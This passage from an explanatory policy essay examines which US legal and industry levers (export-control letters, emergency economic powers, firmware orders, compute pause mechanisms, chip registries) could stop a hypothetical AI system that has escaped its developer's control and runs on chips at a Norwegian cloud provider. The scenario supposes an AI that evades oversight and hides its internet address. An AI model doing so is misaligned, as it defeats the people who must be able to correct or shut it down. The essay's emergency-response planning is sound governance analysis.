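The Commerce Department could probably send Nvidia a similar letter about the Norwegian neocloud. Nvidia would then need a license to send the neocloud more accelerators. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security.

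The letter could also cover firmware and paid software, because export rules apply to software as well as hardware. Ordinary drivers are harder to restrict, since the rules generally exempt software published for anyone to download. The chips would keep running even if the letter restricted all of this software.

A letter to the neocloud itself might be more useful. American export rules still apply to advanced chips after they leave the country, and in the Anthropic case the department treated remote access to a model as an export. It could try to treat the developer's remote use of the GPUs as an export too, and forbid the neocloud to keep providing it without a license. A Norwegian company might obey to keep its supply of American chips, even if it doubted that the order was lawful.

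It would have some reason for doubt. Mayer Brown points out that BIS had said in three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the June order, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Rep. Liccardo's office called the order "a significant new application" of export controls in its *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026).

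One of the two legal grounds for the June order would also fit the hypothetical case badly. It concerns the risk that a product will reach a foreign military-intelligence service, but the danger here comes from an AI system that its developer cannot control. The other ground, interim controls on emerging technologies, might be easier to use.

The president could go further by declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act would then allow an order forbidding Americans to deal with the neocloud at all. The president could sign the order within hours, but it would punish the company whose help the government needed most.

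### Whether the government could make Nvidia write new firmware

Export law mainly lets the government forbid a transfer or attach conditions to it. The department could therefore make new firmware a condition of future exports, but it has no obvious power to order Nvidia to write firmware for chips already in Norway.

The emergency powers act allows the president to "direct and compel" certain dealings in foreign property. A government lawyer might argue that this covers an order to disable a foreign company's chips, but using it to make a company create a new product would stretch the law considerably. The Defense Production Act lets the government put its own orders ahead of a company's other business for national defense. But Commerce Department rules let a company decline such an order for an item it does not supply, and Nvidia does not supply firmware that disables accelerators.

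The closest precedent is the dispute between Apple and the FBI. In February 2016 an American judge ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused. It estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. The government dropped the case after about six weeks because it had found another way into the phone, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful.

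The FBI had the phone, but in the hypothetical case the servers belong to a neocloud in another country, which would have to install the firmware and restart all 1,250 of them. A neocloud willing to do that could switch them off instead. A firmware order would therefore be pointless in this emergency, even if Nvidia could write the code overnight.

### What emergency plans ask of chipmakers

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) calls on chipmakers, governments and AI companies to start planning a "Compute Pause Button". It suggests hardware that could shut down a large cluster, remotely or automatically, if the cluster exceeded an agreed limit. This would require a great deal of chipmakers, who would have to build the mechanism into their products.

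But the proposal is meant to prevent dangerous training runs, and it would not necessarily help with an AI system that someone has already trained. Its example limit on a cluster's capacity is 10^20 operations a second. The 10,000 B300s in Norway would perform roughly 2 × 10^19 at 16-bit precision, about a fifth of that, so the limit would not restrict them.

The group also proposes a worldwide registry of chips, which would be more useful that afternoon. Even if the AI system had hidden its internet address, officials with some other clue to which chips it was using could look up who ran them.

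Much of the law on AI emergencies applies to developers. California requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, has called for mandatory reporting and "well-defined government response capabilities" before the next major incident.

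Nvidia could prepare for its role without designing a new chip. It could keep a phone number for reaching each large operator at night, and agree with governments on how to confirm that an emergency request is real. It could also require the cloud providers it certifies to reserve the right to suspend any tenant for a day while they investigate a credible warning. Nvidia's control over new chips works slowly, but a cloud provider could accept such a clause months before anyone needed it. It would be hard to get the clause into contracts with the largest AI developers, which can bargain for the opposite, as OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave shows.
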